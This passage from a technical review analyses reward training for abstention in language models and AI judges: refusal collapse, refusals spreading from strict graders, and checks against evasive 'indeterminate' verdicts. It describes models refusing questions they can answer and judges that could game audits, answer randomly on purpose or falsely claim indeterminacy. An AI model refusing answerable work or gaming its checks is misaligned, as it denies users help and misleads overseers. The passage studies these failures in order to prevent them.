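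a = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−v)).

A gate of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, while a gate of −4.6 gives 0.01. If answering a question gains m points on average, where m = p(1 + L) − L, then the reward pushes the gate with a force of

a(1 − a) × m.

The KL penalty, with weight β (beta), pulls the gate back towards its starting value v₀ with a force of

a(1 − a) × β(v₀ − v).

Both forces contain the factor a(1 − a), where a is the proportion of the time that the policy answers. The factor is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1 per cent of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers one question in ten thousand. A policy that almost never answers therefore gets almost no training signal showing that answering would have earned more reward. The KL divergence averages over the policy's current responses, so it puts very little weight on answers that the policy has stopped giving.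 As a result, the penalty meant to keep the policy near the original model becomes very weak when the policy has moved far away.

The total KL penalty for refusing everything is also small. If the original model answered 88 per cent of the time, a policy that never answers has a divergence of ln(1/0.12) = 2.12. With a weight of 0.01, that reduces the reward by only 0.02. If the divergence were instead averaged over the original model's responses, the penalty would grow without limit as the policy approached total refusal, which would keep it answering occasionally, but standard training doesn't use that version.

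A language model uses the same weights for every question, so training that shifts the gate for one question also shifts the others. If each question had its own gate, none of this would matter much, because the gates for hard questions would drift towards abstaining and those for easy questions towards answering, roughly as Chow's rule prescribes. Suppose 80 per cent of the training questions are hard, with a 25 per cent chance of a right answer, and the rest are easy, with a 95 per cent chance. If L is 4.5, the abstention threshold is 0.82. Answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725.

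| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Answers everything | −2.36 |
| Answers nothing | 0 |
| Answers only the easy questions | 0.145 |

Refusing everything achieves about 94 per cent of the possible improvement. The hard questions quickly lower the shared gate, and a(1 − a) is close to zero by the time only the easy questions offer any further improvement. Che and colleagues prove a "collapse law" for this process, in which the average reward is negative and approaches zero roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time. A developer watching the reward would see steady improvement while the policy stopped answering.

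### When the collapse happens

The proof needs three conditions, and in the model that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one of them prevents the collapse:

- Answering everything loses reward on average, which means that the average chance of being right is below the abstention threshold.
- The questions share a gate, and the gate can respond to differences between questions only within fixed limits.
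- Abstention is something the policy can choose during training.

In theory, the lack of answers is temporary. The policy slowly learns to favour the easy questions, and answering eventually becomes worthwhile again. But the time this takes grows exponentially with how far the gate has to adjust, so a training run may end long before then.

The first condition is easy to meet by accident. Che and colleagues point to a public test of factual knowledge that scores +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. At its launch, at least 33 of the more than 36 leading models scored below zero, so their attempted answers were wrong more often than right. A larger penalty for wrong answers raises the threshold, which makes the condition even easier to meet.

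GRPO changes how the policy collapses into refusal. When a policy answers one time in a thousand, it learns nothing from 99.2 per cent of groups of eight, because they contain only abstentions. Nearly all the other groups contain a single answer. In those groups, GRPO cancels the effect of the penalty's size, as the section on scoring described, so the policy learns as if the threshold were 0.5. Some developers discard groups with identical rewards and sample new ones. Che and colleagues show that this makes each update more effective but takes proportionally more samples, so the policy collapses into refusal after the same number of samples.

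### The collapse in language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5 models on a mixture of trivia questions much like the one in the example. The model's first token had to be "answer" or "refuse", so the researchers could read off the exact probability of answering. They used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which rules out GRPO's distortion as the cause.

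In all three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering 500 new easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. In a control where the rewards on hard questions had no effect and everything else stayed the same, the median stayed at 1.000, so the rewards on hard questions caused the refusals on easy ones. At the end of training, the measured push from the reward was exactly zero, compared with 108 in the control, and the pull of the KL penalty was less than a billionth.

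A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed into refusal within ten updates. Its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 updates, then recovered at some point between updates 6,310 and 7,943. By the end, the median probability of answering was back at 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65 because the model still refused many questions it could answer.

These runs confirm the mechanism, but they don't show how common it is. Che and colleagues chose the mixture to meet their first condition. They gave the model one fixed place to refuse and did not test refusals written in free text. Wei and colleagues' success with the +1/0/−1 reward is compatible with the theory. With retrieved documents, their Llama model started out right slightly more often than wrong, so if the training questions were similar to the benchmark, answering every question earned a slightly positive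 reward on average.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a collapse with the same reward and no documents. Llama 3.1 8B started out right on 38.7 per cent of the questions and wrong on 55.3 per cent, which meets the first condition. When each update used a batch of 64, the policy soon abstained on everything and stopped learning. With larger batches, the only effect was a drop in accuracy early in training. Gao and colleagues blame the collapse on the many groups that contain abstentions and wrong answers but no right ones, because GRPO always favours abstaining in those groups. Wei and colleagues had presented the same feature as a benefit.

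### Taking refusal out of training

Che and colleagues propose that the policy answer every question in training and state its confidence. The developer then withholds low-confidence answers when people use the model. Training uses the previous section's combined reward for correctness and calibration, but with k, the weight on calibration, below 1. At k = 1, the value Damani and colleagues used, a policy that is never right and gives zero confidence has no immediate incentive to improve.

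Confidence can't get stuck in the same way, because every response includes an answer that the grader can mark right or wrong. But a developer can bring the problem back by giving every confidence below the threshold the same score. When Che and colleagues did this in a simulation, the policy had no training signal in that range, and its confidence drifted to the threshold.

With k = 0.5 and the same mixture of questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent, and the share of questions on which its confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47 to about 80 per cent. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model ended at 94 per cent accuracy, with its confidence above the threshold on 98 per cent of questions. A small added layer read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiments don't show whether a model could learn to write down a reliable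 number. The theory also assumes that a program grades the answers. If an AI judge gave some credit for hedging, the confidence score would no longer be exactly proper.

In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also leave confidence out of the training reward. They train a model only to answer correctly, then use a separate estimator to withhold its least certain answers. On three sets of factual questions, 26.0 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 26.9 per cent for models that were trained with the +1/0/−1 reward and answered the same number of questions. The difference is small, but a developer can adjust the estimator's threshold at any time.

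Adjusting the reward gave much less control. When Zhang and colleagues retrained their models with a reward of −0.5, 0 or +0.5 for abstaining, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, abstentions more than doubled over the same range, so the effect of this reward evidently depends on the data or the training set-up.

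Other remedies keep abstention in training but change when it is rewarded. Gao and colleagues give an abstention 1 point if none of the samples in its group is right and −1 if at least one is. For half the data in an initial stage, they reward only right answers. Llama ended up right on 42.7 per cent of questions and wrong on 16.7 per cent, compared with 34.9 and 11.5 per cent under the +1/0/−1 reward. When they rewarded only right answers throughout the initial stage, the policy stopped abstaining and never started again, because training can't reinforce a response that the policy no longer samples. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, lowers the reward for refusing whenever a batch contains more refusals than expected.

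### How a judge's doubts spread to a kind of question

Blanket refusal shows up in the abstention rate, but Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a narrower loss that is much harder to notice. In 814 runs, they trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer got a reward of 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run consisted of 120 GRPO updates on 750 questions, with a fairly strong KL penalty, and they tested the policy on other questions.

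The graders included the answer key and several AI judges that saw only the question and the proposed answer. Each judge gave a probability that the answer was correct. With a cut-off of 0.5, a judge based on Qwen3.5 9B accepted 70 to 80 per cent of the answers, including many wrong ones, and the policies learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the cut-off until the judge accepted only 35 per cent, which required a probability above 0.98. The judge then rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

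In one dataset, 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama got twelve of them right before training, and the strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. Yue and Vance then tested Llama on former states that were not in the training questions. Before training, it had named 187 of these capitals correctly, and after training it refused to give 98 per cent of them, including the capitals of the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. It refused only 1 per cent of the present-day capitals it had previously named correctly, and it still gave the capital of Kazakhstan.

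| Grader | Former-state capitals refused by Llama (%) | By Qwen (%) | All new questions refused by Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Qwen judge, cut-off 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% | 98 | 82 | 61 |
| Majority of five judges, accepting 35% | 95 | 85 | 65 |

The first two columns count only capitals that the policy knew before training. Strictness explains part of the loss. Yue and Vance trained policies using the answer key but rejected right answers at random, often enough that the policies abstained as often as those trained by strict judges. Llama then refused 50 per cent of the former-state capitals and Qwen refused 19 per cent. The rest of the loss must come from which answers the judges rejected.

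### Changing twelve verdicts by hand

To isolate the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of its verdicts and edited only those on the twelve former-state capitals that Llama knew. One pair of lists came from the Qwen judge at a lenient cut-off, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5 per cent of the unseen former-state capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90 per cent when all twelve were rejected. Across three runs of each, refusals ranged from 0 to 13 per cent with the answers accepted and from 79 to 100 per cent with them rejected.

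They repeated the test with strict verdicts copied from another judge, Mistral-Nemo, and varied the number of rejections.

| Rejected, out of twelve | Unseen former-state capitals refused by Llama (%) | By Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 15 |
| 4 | 85 | 41 |
| 8 | 91 | 81 |
| 12 | 97 | 76 |

Four verdicts out of 750 were enough to make Llama lose most of the category. Each figure comes from only two runs, and one of the Llama runs with no rejections still lost 54 per cent, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the overall pattern is clear in both models.

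The rejections spread because a policy can tell from the wording that a question is about a former state. In another test, Yue and Vance rejected most correct answers to certain types of question, and about 87 per cent of the effect on the training questions carried over to new questions of those types. When they instead rejected answers to a random half of each type's questions, almost nothing carried over. A judge's errors about single answers didn't spread much either. Policies memorized wrong answers that a lenient judge had accepted, but seldom gave similar ones to new questions.

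The policies also distinguished former-state capitals from present-day ones more sharply than their judges did. With the strict judges, Llama refused 62 to 95 per cent of the questions about former states where its own judge would have accepted the capital. A judge based on OLMo rejected 46 per cent of Llama's right answers about present-day capitals, but the Llama trained with it refused only 5 per cent of those questions.

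### Why juries and averages missed it

Several judges don't correct each other here, because they doubt the same answers. When one of four judges rejected a right answer in this dataset, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 per cent of the time. The majority of five judges was better than any single judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, but at the strict cut-off it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve capitals. A more lenient jury would have rejected fewer, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with one.

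The loss is hard to see in the usual statistics because a strict judge mostly changes which questions a policy abstains on, rather than how many. Across three datasets, policies trained by strict judges abstained on 25.5 questions whose answers they knew per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often. In the test with lenient edited verdicts, Llama abstained on 8 per cent of ordinary new questions when the twelve answers were accepted and on 6 per cent when they were rejected, so the version that had stopped answering questions about the capitals looked slightly more willing to answer.

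Refusal also spread to new questions of the form "In what country is X?" Before training, Llama's answers to these had been right and almost perfectly consistent. Llama refused 83 per cent of them after training with the strict judges, 42 per cent after training with random rejections and 3 per cent after training with the answer key.

### Blocking "I don't know"

To check whether the policies had forgotten the capitals, Yue and Vance prevented them from refusing. If a response began with "I don't know", the program blocked the first token of that phrase and generated the response again. It repeated this for other refusals, up to five times. Across the four strict judges, Llama then gave the right capital for 95 per cent of the former states it had refused to answer about, and Qwen for 90 per cent, so training had mainly changed their willingness to answer.

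In 31 of the 814 runs, however, the policy ended up saying "I don't know" to at least 95 per cent of new questions. These included four of the six runs in which Qwen trained with the answer key on NQ-open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. The key accepted only a short list of exact answers and rejected more than a third of the answers that a more careful check found right. When Yue and Vance blocked refusals in these four runs, the policies were right on 4 per cent of new questions, compared with 26 per cent for the untrained model. So these policies had also become worse at answering, unlike the collapsed models of Che and colleagues.

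The collapse law is a plausible explanation for why the runs that collapsed refused every question. Qwen matched the answer key on about a quarter of the questions, but answering was worthwhile only with at least a 50 per cent chance of a match, so answering everything lost reward on average. Yue and Vance did not test this explanation, and two of the six runs did not collapse.

### Letting the policy grade itself

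If a policy learns a judge's uncertainty but little of its knowledge, it may not need a judge to learn when to abstain. Before training the model, Yue and Vance sampled 32 of its answers to each training question. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the answer key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

This reward averaged only 0.2 points below the real answer key on a 100-point scale (95 per cent interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). Llama refused 11 per cent of the questions about capitals of former states and Qwen refused 9 per cent, and none of the 18 runs collapsed. Sonnet did better by 2.0 points and a judge that could see the correct answer did better by 3.1, but using Sonnet requires a much stronger model and the other judge requires labels.

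The method relies on the model's answers being right when its samples match. On trivia questions, Qwen's answers with 20 to 25 matching samples were right only 47 per cent of the time, and training on them left it 3.4 points below the answer key. Requiring 27 matching samples fixed this, but a developer needs some labelled questions to find the right threshold.

### What carries over to "indeterminate"

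None of these experiments trained a judge or offered the verdict "indeterminate". The policies declined to answer factual questions and did not claim that no answer existed, so any conclusions about judges are inferences from these results. Yue and Vance also looked for the same pattern in open-ended requests but could not test for it, because the judges' rejections there did not cluster by category.

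The equations for the gate describe a choice between any two fixed responses, so they should also apply to a judge choosing between a guess and "indeterminate". The direction in which the judge drifts depends on the average rewards. If every training question resembled the hard one in the section on scoring, with a penalty of 1 for a false claim, the judge should drift towards guessing. If labellers had marked half of the determinate questions "indeterminate", the drift would reverse. Correcting the labels later might not help, because a judge that gives the same verdict in all eight samples receives the same reward for each and learns nothing.

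Abstention carries less risk for a judge with two verdicts than for a model answering open questions, because at L = 1 a judge that knows its own chances never loses on average by answering. But at L = 3, the first condition for collapse holds whenever the judge's average accuracy is below 75 per cent. The repair by Che and colleagues suggests another reason to have a judge report q and r on every question and let the developer turn them into a verdict afterwards, which is that neither number gives the judge a way to skip the question.

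The spread of refusals is harder to predict. If a dozen training questions about men of borderline height are labelled "indeterminate", a judge might learn to apply that label to every question about height, including whether a man of 195 centimetres is tall. If labellers call a few open conjectures indeterminate, the judge might apply the label to all of them. Some spread is useful, since a judge that recognizes borderline cases of "tall" should also recognize borderline cases of "bald". Contrasting examples may help the judge learn which questions to call indeterminate. In the experiments of Yue and Vance, Llama kept answering questions about present-day capitals when the grader accepted most of those answers, but stopped answering many of them when the grader rejected answers about both kinds of capital.

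Rewarding a judge for agreeing with itself would not teach it to recognize when a question has no determinate answer. It might say in all 32 samples that a man who measures 178 centimetres is tall, although no fact determines whether he is. It might also split evenly on whether a theorem is true, even though the theorem has a proof.

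## How to tell a sound "no determinate answer" from an evasion

A developer can catch a false verdict of "indeterminate" only by knowing that the question has an answer. An answer key shows this for a school mathematics problem, but nobody has a key for open conjectures or disputed causal claims, where developers most need AI judges. An evasive "indeterminate" can read just like a sound one, because both can mention hidden assumptions and conflicting evidence.

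### A model trained to refuse unsupported claims

*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) comes closest to testing whether training can produce sound refusals without making a model refuse indiscriminately. Yin trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse causal claims that the evidence does not support because of a statistical flaw, such as a confounding factor or a sample containing only survivors. In the main test, Yin told the model to act on the flawed analysis, without inviting it to check anything.

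The model first learned to imitate 1,063 example answers. It then trained with GRPO, with an AI judge grading its answers and a penalty of 1 for refusing a sound claim. For comparison, Yin trained a second copy on the same examples with the answers shuffled so that they no longer matched the claims.

| Model | Unsupported claims correctly refused (%) | Sound claims refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25 | 8.9 |
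| Reasoning model without this training | 10 | 28.5 |
| After training | 100 | 1.1 |
| After training on shuffled answers | 5 | 91.1 |

The trained model identified the flaw in each unsupported claim and accepted nearly all of the 281 sound ones, so it had not simply learned to refuse. Shuffling the answers had the opposite effect. Yin shuffled them only in the imitation stage, but 60 GRPO updates with the correct labels did not reverse this effect.

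The result is less solid than it looks. It comes from a single author, and the 40 outputs behind each figure in the first column are repeated answers to eight templates. The training examples came from the same families of tasks as the templates, and Yin did not document a check for overlap between the two. The raters were two sessions of AI models, and Yin did not record which models. They rated the outputs blind to which model had written each one, and they agreed on all 160. An automatic judge was much less reliable, scoring the shuffled model at 56.2 per cent when the raters gave it 5 per cent. The second column relies on automatic scoring, although the raters rechecked 18 of the trained model's verdicts on sound claims and found at most one false refusal.

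It is also unclear what the model learned. Imitation alone reached 100 per cent, so the experiment can't show that the reward added anything. When Yin explicitly asked for an evaluation, the untrained model already refused correctly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, so training may mainly have taught it to do this without being asked. Raters saw almost no active checking of numbers, so the model may recognize flawed claims by their wording. The verdict "the evidence does not support this" also differs from "indeterminate", because a causal claim based on a biased sample may still be true.

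Even a low rate of false "no determinate answer" verdicts could be a problem where indeterminate questions are rare. Suppose a judge catches every indeterminate question, wrongly flags 1.1 per cent of the others, and faces 10,000 questions of which 100 are indeterminate. It will give the verdict correctly 100 times and wrongly about 109 times.

Developers therefore need ways to test individual claims and to make evasion less rewarding. Researchers have tried most of the methods below on models that answer questions, but only one of them on judges.

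| Method | Tested on |
|---|---|
| Mix in questions with known answers | Judges and answering models |
| Force an answer after the claim | Answering models |
| Require a missing fact | Answering models |
| Require two fair readings with opposite answers | Proposal |
| Decide whether the question is answerable before solving it | Answering models |
| Lower the reward for abstaining as success rises | Answering models |
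| Set the abstention threshold after training | Answering models |
| Rescore the verdict when someone settles the question | Proposal |

### Mixing in questions with known answers

A developer can add determinate questions with known answers to a judge's workload and count how often the judge calls them indeterminate. These questions must be about as hard as the real ones, because easy questions won't expose a judge that evades only hard ones.

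*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses short answers to science questions, constructed so that the right verdict on each of ten checklist points is known. An early version was so easy that the judges' totals correlated almost perfectly with the right ones, which left no errors to study. On a harder set of 210 answers, the judge got 4.72 per cent of the points wrong, usually by being too lenient. It also failed to score 30 answers, all to three of the 15 questions. An average over the whole set would hide that concentration, so it helps to count missing verdicts separately for each kind of question.

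The audit also needs questions with no right answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave models 5,314 legal items and asked them to pick the correct holding (the rule that a court decision stands for) or say that no option was correct. 1,670 of the items had no correct option. The task is close to an AI judge's because it involves choosing between finished statements. One model, Jev, wrongly abstained on 26.2 per cent of the items that had a correct holding, while every general language model did so on fewer than 8 per cent. But those language models picked a wrong holding on 37.8 to 85.6 per cent of the items without a correct one. A developer who counted only false abstentions would have preferred the language models and missed these errors.

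Two tests of judges with a "not applicable" option show similarly mixed behaviour. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) altered items for judges that assess images and text. On one type of alteration, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL abstained nearly half the time, but LLaVA-Critic, a model built for judging, rarely did. When the judges did give a score, it was as unreliable as before. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judge assigned a higher probability to "not applicable" on dialogues where more human raters had chosen that option (a rank correlation of 0.62 over 25 dialogues). On another dataset, six of eight abstentions were on responses that people had given the top rating. Those raters had no option to abstain, so their ratings don't show whether they would have.

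A judge could game the audit by learning to recognize the added questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) found that a simple program that looked only at which words a question contained could separate answerable from unanswerable questions in a popular test set with an AUROC of 0.87. The AUROC is the probability that a random question from one group gets a higher score than a random question from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When both groups came from the same internet forum, the AUROC fell to 0.59, so a developer should take the added questions from the same source as the real ones, or use pairs that differ in only one fact. *AbstentionBench* makes pairs by copying a problem and deleting everything before the final question, though a judge may recognize the copy by its shorter length.

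The audit also needs enough added questions of each kind, because Yue and Vance found that refusals can spread through one kind while the average hardly changes. If a judge makes no false claims on 30 questions of a given kind, its true rate of false claims could still be nearly 10 per cent. The answers must also be beyond reasonable dispute. If a question has several acceptable ratings, as many did in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the audit will penalize correct verdicts.

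### Making the judge answer anyway

After a judge says "indeterminate", a developer can remove that option and ask again. If the forced answers are right more often than chance, the judge had useful information that it left out of its verdict.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three question-answering models logic problems in which every conclusion was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5 per cent of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. "Indeterminate" and the meaningless options "Triangular" and "Cerulean" had much the same effect. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to questions with four options made little difference.

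When the models had to answer the problems they had abandoned, they got about 66 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If a model either knows the answer or tosses a coin, it knew about a third of them (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66). Many of these abstentions could still have been sensible, since a model that is 66 per cent sure should abstain if the threshold is 0.75. But when asked whether they had been unable to solve the problem or the problem was objectively unanswerable, the models chose "unanswerable" for 94.6 to 100 per cent of these cases, although every problem had an answer. A judge with the same habit would say "no determinate answer" when it was only unsure.

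In other experiments, answers to the declined questions suggest that abstentions were better targeted. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained a model to answer from retrieved documents or abstain. The model was right on 53.8 per cent of the questions it chose to answer. When made to answer those it had declined, it was right on only 10.9 per cent. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave the declined problems to a version of the model trained without a penalty for errors. On a mathematics benchmark, that version solved a third of the problems declined by the model trained with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 10, the model declined about a third of all the problems, and the version without a penalty solved 75.2 per cent of those. Under the +1/0/−L rule, a penalty of 10 sets the threshold at 0.91, so the reward encourages declining a problem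 with a 75 per cent chance of success, even though this looks evasive.

A right answer also doesn't prove that the judge had enough evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) withheld the evidence for some claims and did not treat a definite verdict on them as a clear error, because models can often answer from memory. The method still needs an answer key, since consistent forced answers don't show that a question has a determinate answer.

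If a developer rewards "indeterminate" whenever the judge's forced answers look random, the judge can earn the reward by answering at random on purpose. The developer should therefore also reward correct forced answers wherever an answer key exists, so that the judge loses reward by deliberately answering at random.

### Asking for a reason that someone can check

A developer can also withhold credit for an "indeterminate" verdict unless the judge gives a reason that another person or program can test. This puts the burden of proof on the judge when it claims that a question has no determinate answer.

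When information is missing, *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) suggests treating a medical case as determinable if the conclusion is the same for every possible value of the missing facts. Suppose treatment is due at three points on a clinical scale, and one item worth a single point is missing. A patient with four points qualifies whatever the missing item is. A patient with two points may or may not qualify. A judge can prove that the second case cannot be decided by giving two values for the missing item that lead to opposite conclusions. For the pizza question, the two values could be totals of eight and twelve slices.

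The models in *ClinDet-Bench* sometimes gave conclusions when the missing facts mattered, and sometimes declined to give them when those facts made no difference. Across models and prompts, fewer premature conclusions tended to go with more unnecessary abstentions.

For vague questions, the proposed equivalent proof is a pair of fair readings with opposite answers, such as two ordinary cut-offs for "tall". Someone would have to decide which readings are fair. On a hard theorem, a judge could get around this requirement by inventing an odd reading under which the theorem fails. Philosophers also disagree about whether the universes of sets that give opposite answers to the continuum hypothesis are all legitimate. The requirement would also reject some sound claims of "no determinate answer", since nobody before Newton, for example, could have supplied the two readings of "heavier than".

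In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to identify what information a question is missing, such as the definition of y in a question that asks for x² + y. On unanswerable questions, the model received a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a small AI judge decided that its explanation matched a reference. On answerable questions, it received 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

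The extra 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing means a model can be much less sure that a question is unanswerable and still gain by refusing. Let u be the probability that the question is unanswerable, and suppose the model's only alternative is a wrong answer, which scores 0. Refusing without the right explanation scores 0.3u − (1 − u) on average, which is positive only when u is above 0.77. Refusing with the right explanation scores u − (1 − u), which is positive when u is above 0.5.

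Training raised correct refusals on the researchers' own test from 9.4 to 68.1 per cent, and refusals that also named the missing information from 0.6 to 55.1 per cent. Most of this gain didn't come from the reward for explanations. A version trained without that reward still refused correctly 64.5 per cent of the time and named the missing information 50.2 per cent of the time. It also made fewer false refusals, 17.2 per cent compared with 20.4 per cent with the reward. So the reward improved explanations slightly but did not reduce evasion.

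Asking for objections can even make things worse. When Wagner prompted a model to check a question's premises, the model challenged sound and false premises alike, with 57 per cent false challenges. Requiring reasons therefore works only if the checker can reject bad ones, and a judge trained against a weak checker may just learn which reasons the checker accepts.

### Deciding whether a question is answerable first

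A model that may declare a question unanswerable at any point can use that verdict as a way out when its solution fails. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the model decide before it starts solving. Despite its name, the paper's method, Judge-Then-Solve (JTS), trains models that answer questions rather than AI judges. The model first examines the information it has and writes "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop. Otherwise it must solve the problem.

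Its main purpose is to correct the opposite fault. Before training, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model identified missing information in 45.3 per cent of underspecified questions but abstained on only 18.6 per cent. In the remaining cases where it identified the gap, it made something up. The reward is 1 for abstaining on an underspecified question and −1 for abstaining on a well-defined one. It also gives credit when the final response agrees with the initial decision.

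| Model | Abstained on underspecified questions, before and after (%) | Answered well-defined questions, before and after (%) | Correct on well-defined questions, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B | 18.6 → 88.5 | 100 → 92.4 | 91.8 → 86.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 21.1 → 72.4 | 100 → 94.7 | 97.5 → 93.4 |

After training, both models abstained in more than 99 per cent of the cases where they noticed a gap. But they also began to decline 5 to 8 per cent of well-defined questions, despite the penalty, when previously they had attempted them all. Ordinary GRPO with the same abstention rewards but no initial decision raised abstention only to 52.7 and 63.6 per cent, and the models still answered at least 99 per cent of well-defined questions. Gu and colleagues ran each training set-up only once.

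A judge could game the method by guessing from the first few lines that a problem will be hard and calling it unanswerable, which would also save it a lot of work. The reward discourages this by giving −1 for a false abstention and 0 for a wrong answer to a well-defined question. However, this works only when the developer knows which questions are well defined. Deciding early can also lead to mistakes, because sometimes a contradiction in a problem appears only halfway through the solution, after the judge has committed to a verdict it cannot change.

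Wagner's measurements support treating the two decisions separately. In five models, confidence in the answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but it barely distinguished questions the model got wrong from questions that had no answer. Small classifiers that read the models' internal states did much better at the second task, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, though much of that success came from wording. On the forum questions, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption, the classifiers' AUROCs fell to between 0.69 and 0.78, while the models' confidence stayed close to chance. A developer could use such classifiers to pick out suspicious claims for review. Using their output as a reward would be riskier, because training might change the internal states rather than the judgement.

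### Rewards that follow difficulty

TIAR, a method from Pan and colleagues, rewards abstaining on a question less when more of the model's attempts at it are right. Each abstention gets a bonus of 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempts that are right. Suppose a model abstains in four of eight samples, gets one right and gets three wrong. Then p is 0.25 and each abstention gains 0.5. If it gets three right and one wrong instead, p is 0.75 and each abstention loses 0.5.

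TIAR adds the bonus after GRPO has calculated the advantages. Changing the reward instead would raise the group's average on hard questions and so weaken the signal from the few right answers. A version that did this lost 0.76 percentage points of accuracy. TIAR did better than the fixed +1/0/−1 reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, and each result comes from a single training run.

The bonus discourages abstaining on easy questions, but it doesn't distinguish hard questions from indeterminate ones. All 656 training questions had answers, and the bonus was largest when every attempt failed. This is defensible for "I don't know", but giving the same bonus for "indeterminate" would reward the judge most for making a false claim about the problems it could not solve.

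### Setting the threshold after training

A developer can remove the incentive to evade by leaving abstention out of the training reward and withholding low-confidence answers afterwards, as Che and colleagues propose. Zhang and colleagues take the same approach and also examined what a model gains from learning to abstain during training. They compared models trained with the +1/0/−1 reward with untrained models, using a program to withhold the untrained models' least certain answers so that both groups answered at the same rate. With the best estimator, an average of 84.6 per cent of the answers withheld from the untrained models were wrong. The trained models had originally got 84.3 per cent of the questions they declined wrong. They still made fewer errors than the untrained models, because they had become better at answering rather than at choosing when to abstain.

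Training for accuracy and setting the threshold afterwards did only slightly better than the +1/0/−1 reward, but its average error rate was 8.1 and 9.4 percentage points lower than those of two other ways of training models to abstain. Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, so the researchers needed an estimator they could refit to the trained model. Davidov and colleagues give the operator similar control with an adjustable reward for stopping partway through a solution.

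This approach leaves the judge little to gain from pretending to be unsure, but somebody still has to choose the threshold. A company that wants to avoid controversy could set it so high that the judge never commits to an answer on sensitive topics. The method also produces only abstentions, not "indeterminate" verdicts, so a judge that may give those verdicts would still need a separate estimate of q and labels to train that estimate.

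### Scoring the verdict again when the answer arrives

Some questions, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, can't be labeled until someone settles them. A developer could store each verdict with its date and score it once the question is settled. Forecasting models already train on outcomes that become known later, but none of the experiments described here applied this method to claims of indeterminacy.

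The penalty would have to allow for questions that stay open. If one in five of the relevant questions is likely to be settled in time, a penalty of 5 for a false claim averages out to 1. The delay also matters because, by the time an answer arrives, the developer may have replaced the judge, and the new judge's training data may include the answer. The stored verdicts would then be more useful for comparing training methods than for correcting a particular model.

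Late scoring can expose a false claim that a question has no determinate answer, but it can seldom confirm a sound one, because a question that stays open for 50 years may be indeterminate or just very hard. People also tend to settle the easier or more fashionable questions, so the settled ones are not a random sample. A judge could exploit this by making false claims only about questions that nobody is likely to settle soon.

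### When penalties bring back forced verdicts

Each of these methods makes it harder to claim indeterminacy falsely, but most also hinder honest claims. In *Abstain-R1*, raising the penalty for a false "I don't know" from 0 to 1 cut false refusals from 36.2 to 20.4 per cent and raised accuracy on answerable questions from 46.1 to 57.2 per cent, but it also cut correct refusals from 82.4 to 68.1 per cent.

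The effect can be stronger when a developer combines a penalty with a fallible check of reasons. Suppose a judge is 80 per cent sure that a question is indeterminate, and the checker wrongly rejects 30 per cent of sound reasons. An accepted claim earns 1, and every rejected or false claim loses F. The average reward for claiming indeterminacy is

0.8 × (0.7 − 0.3F) − 0.2F.

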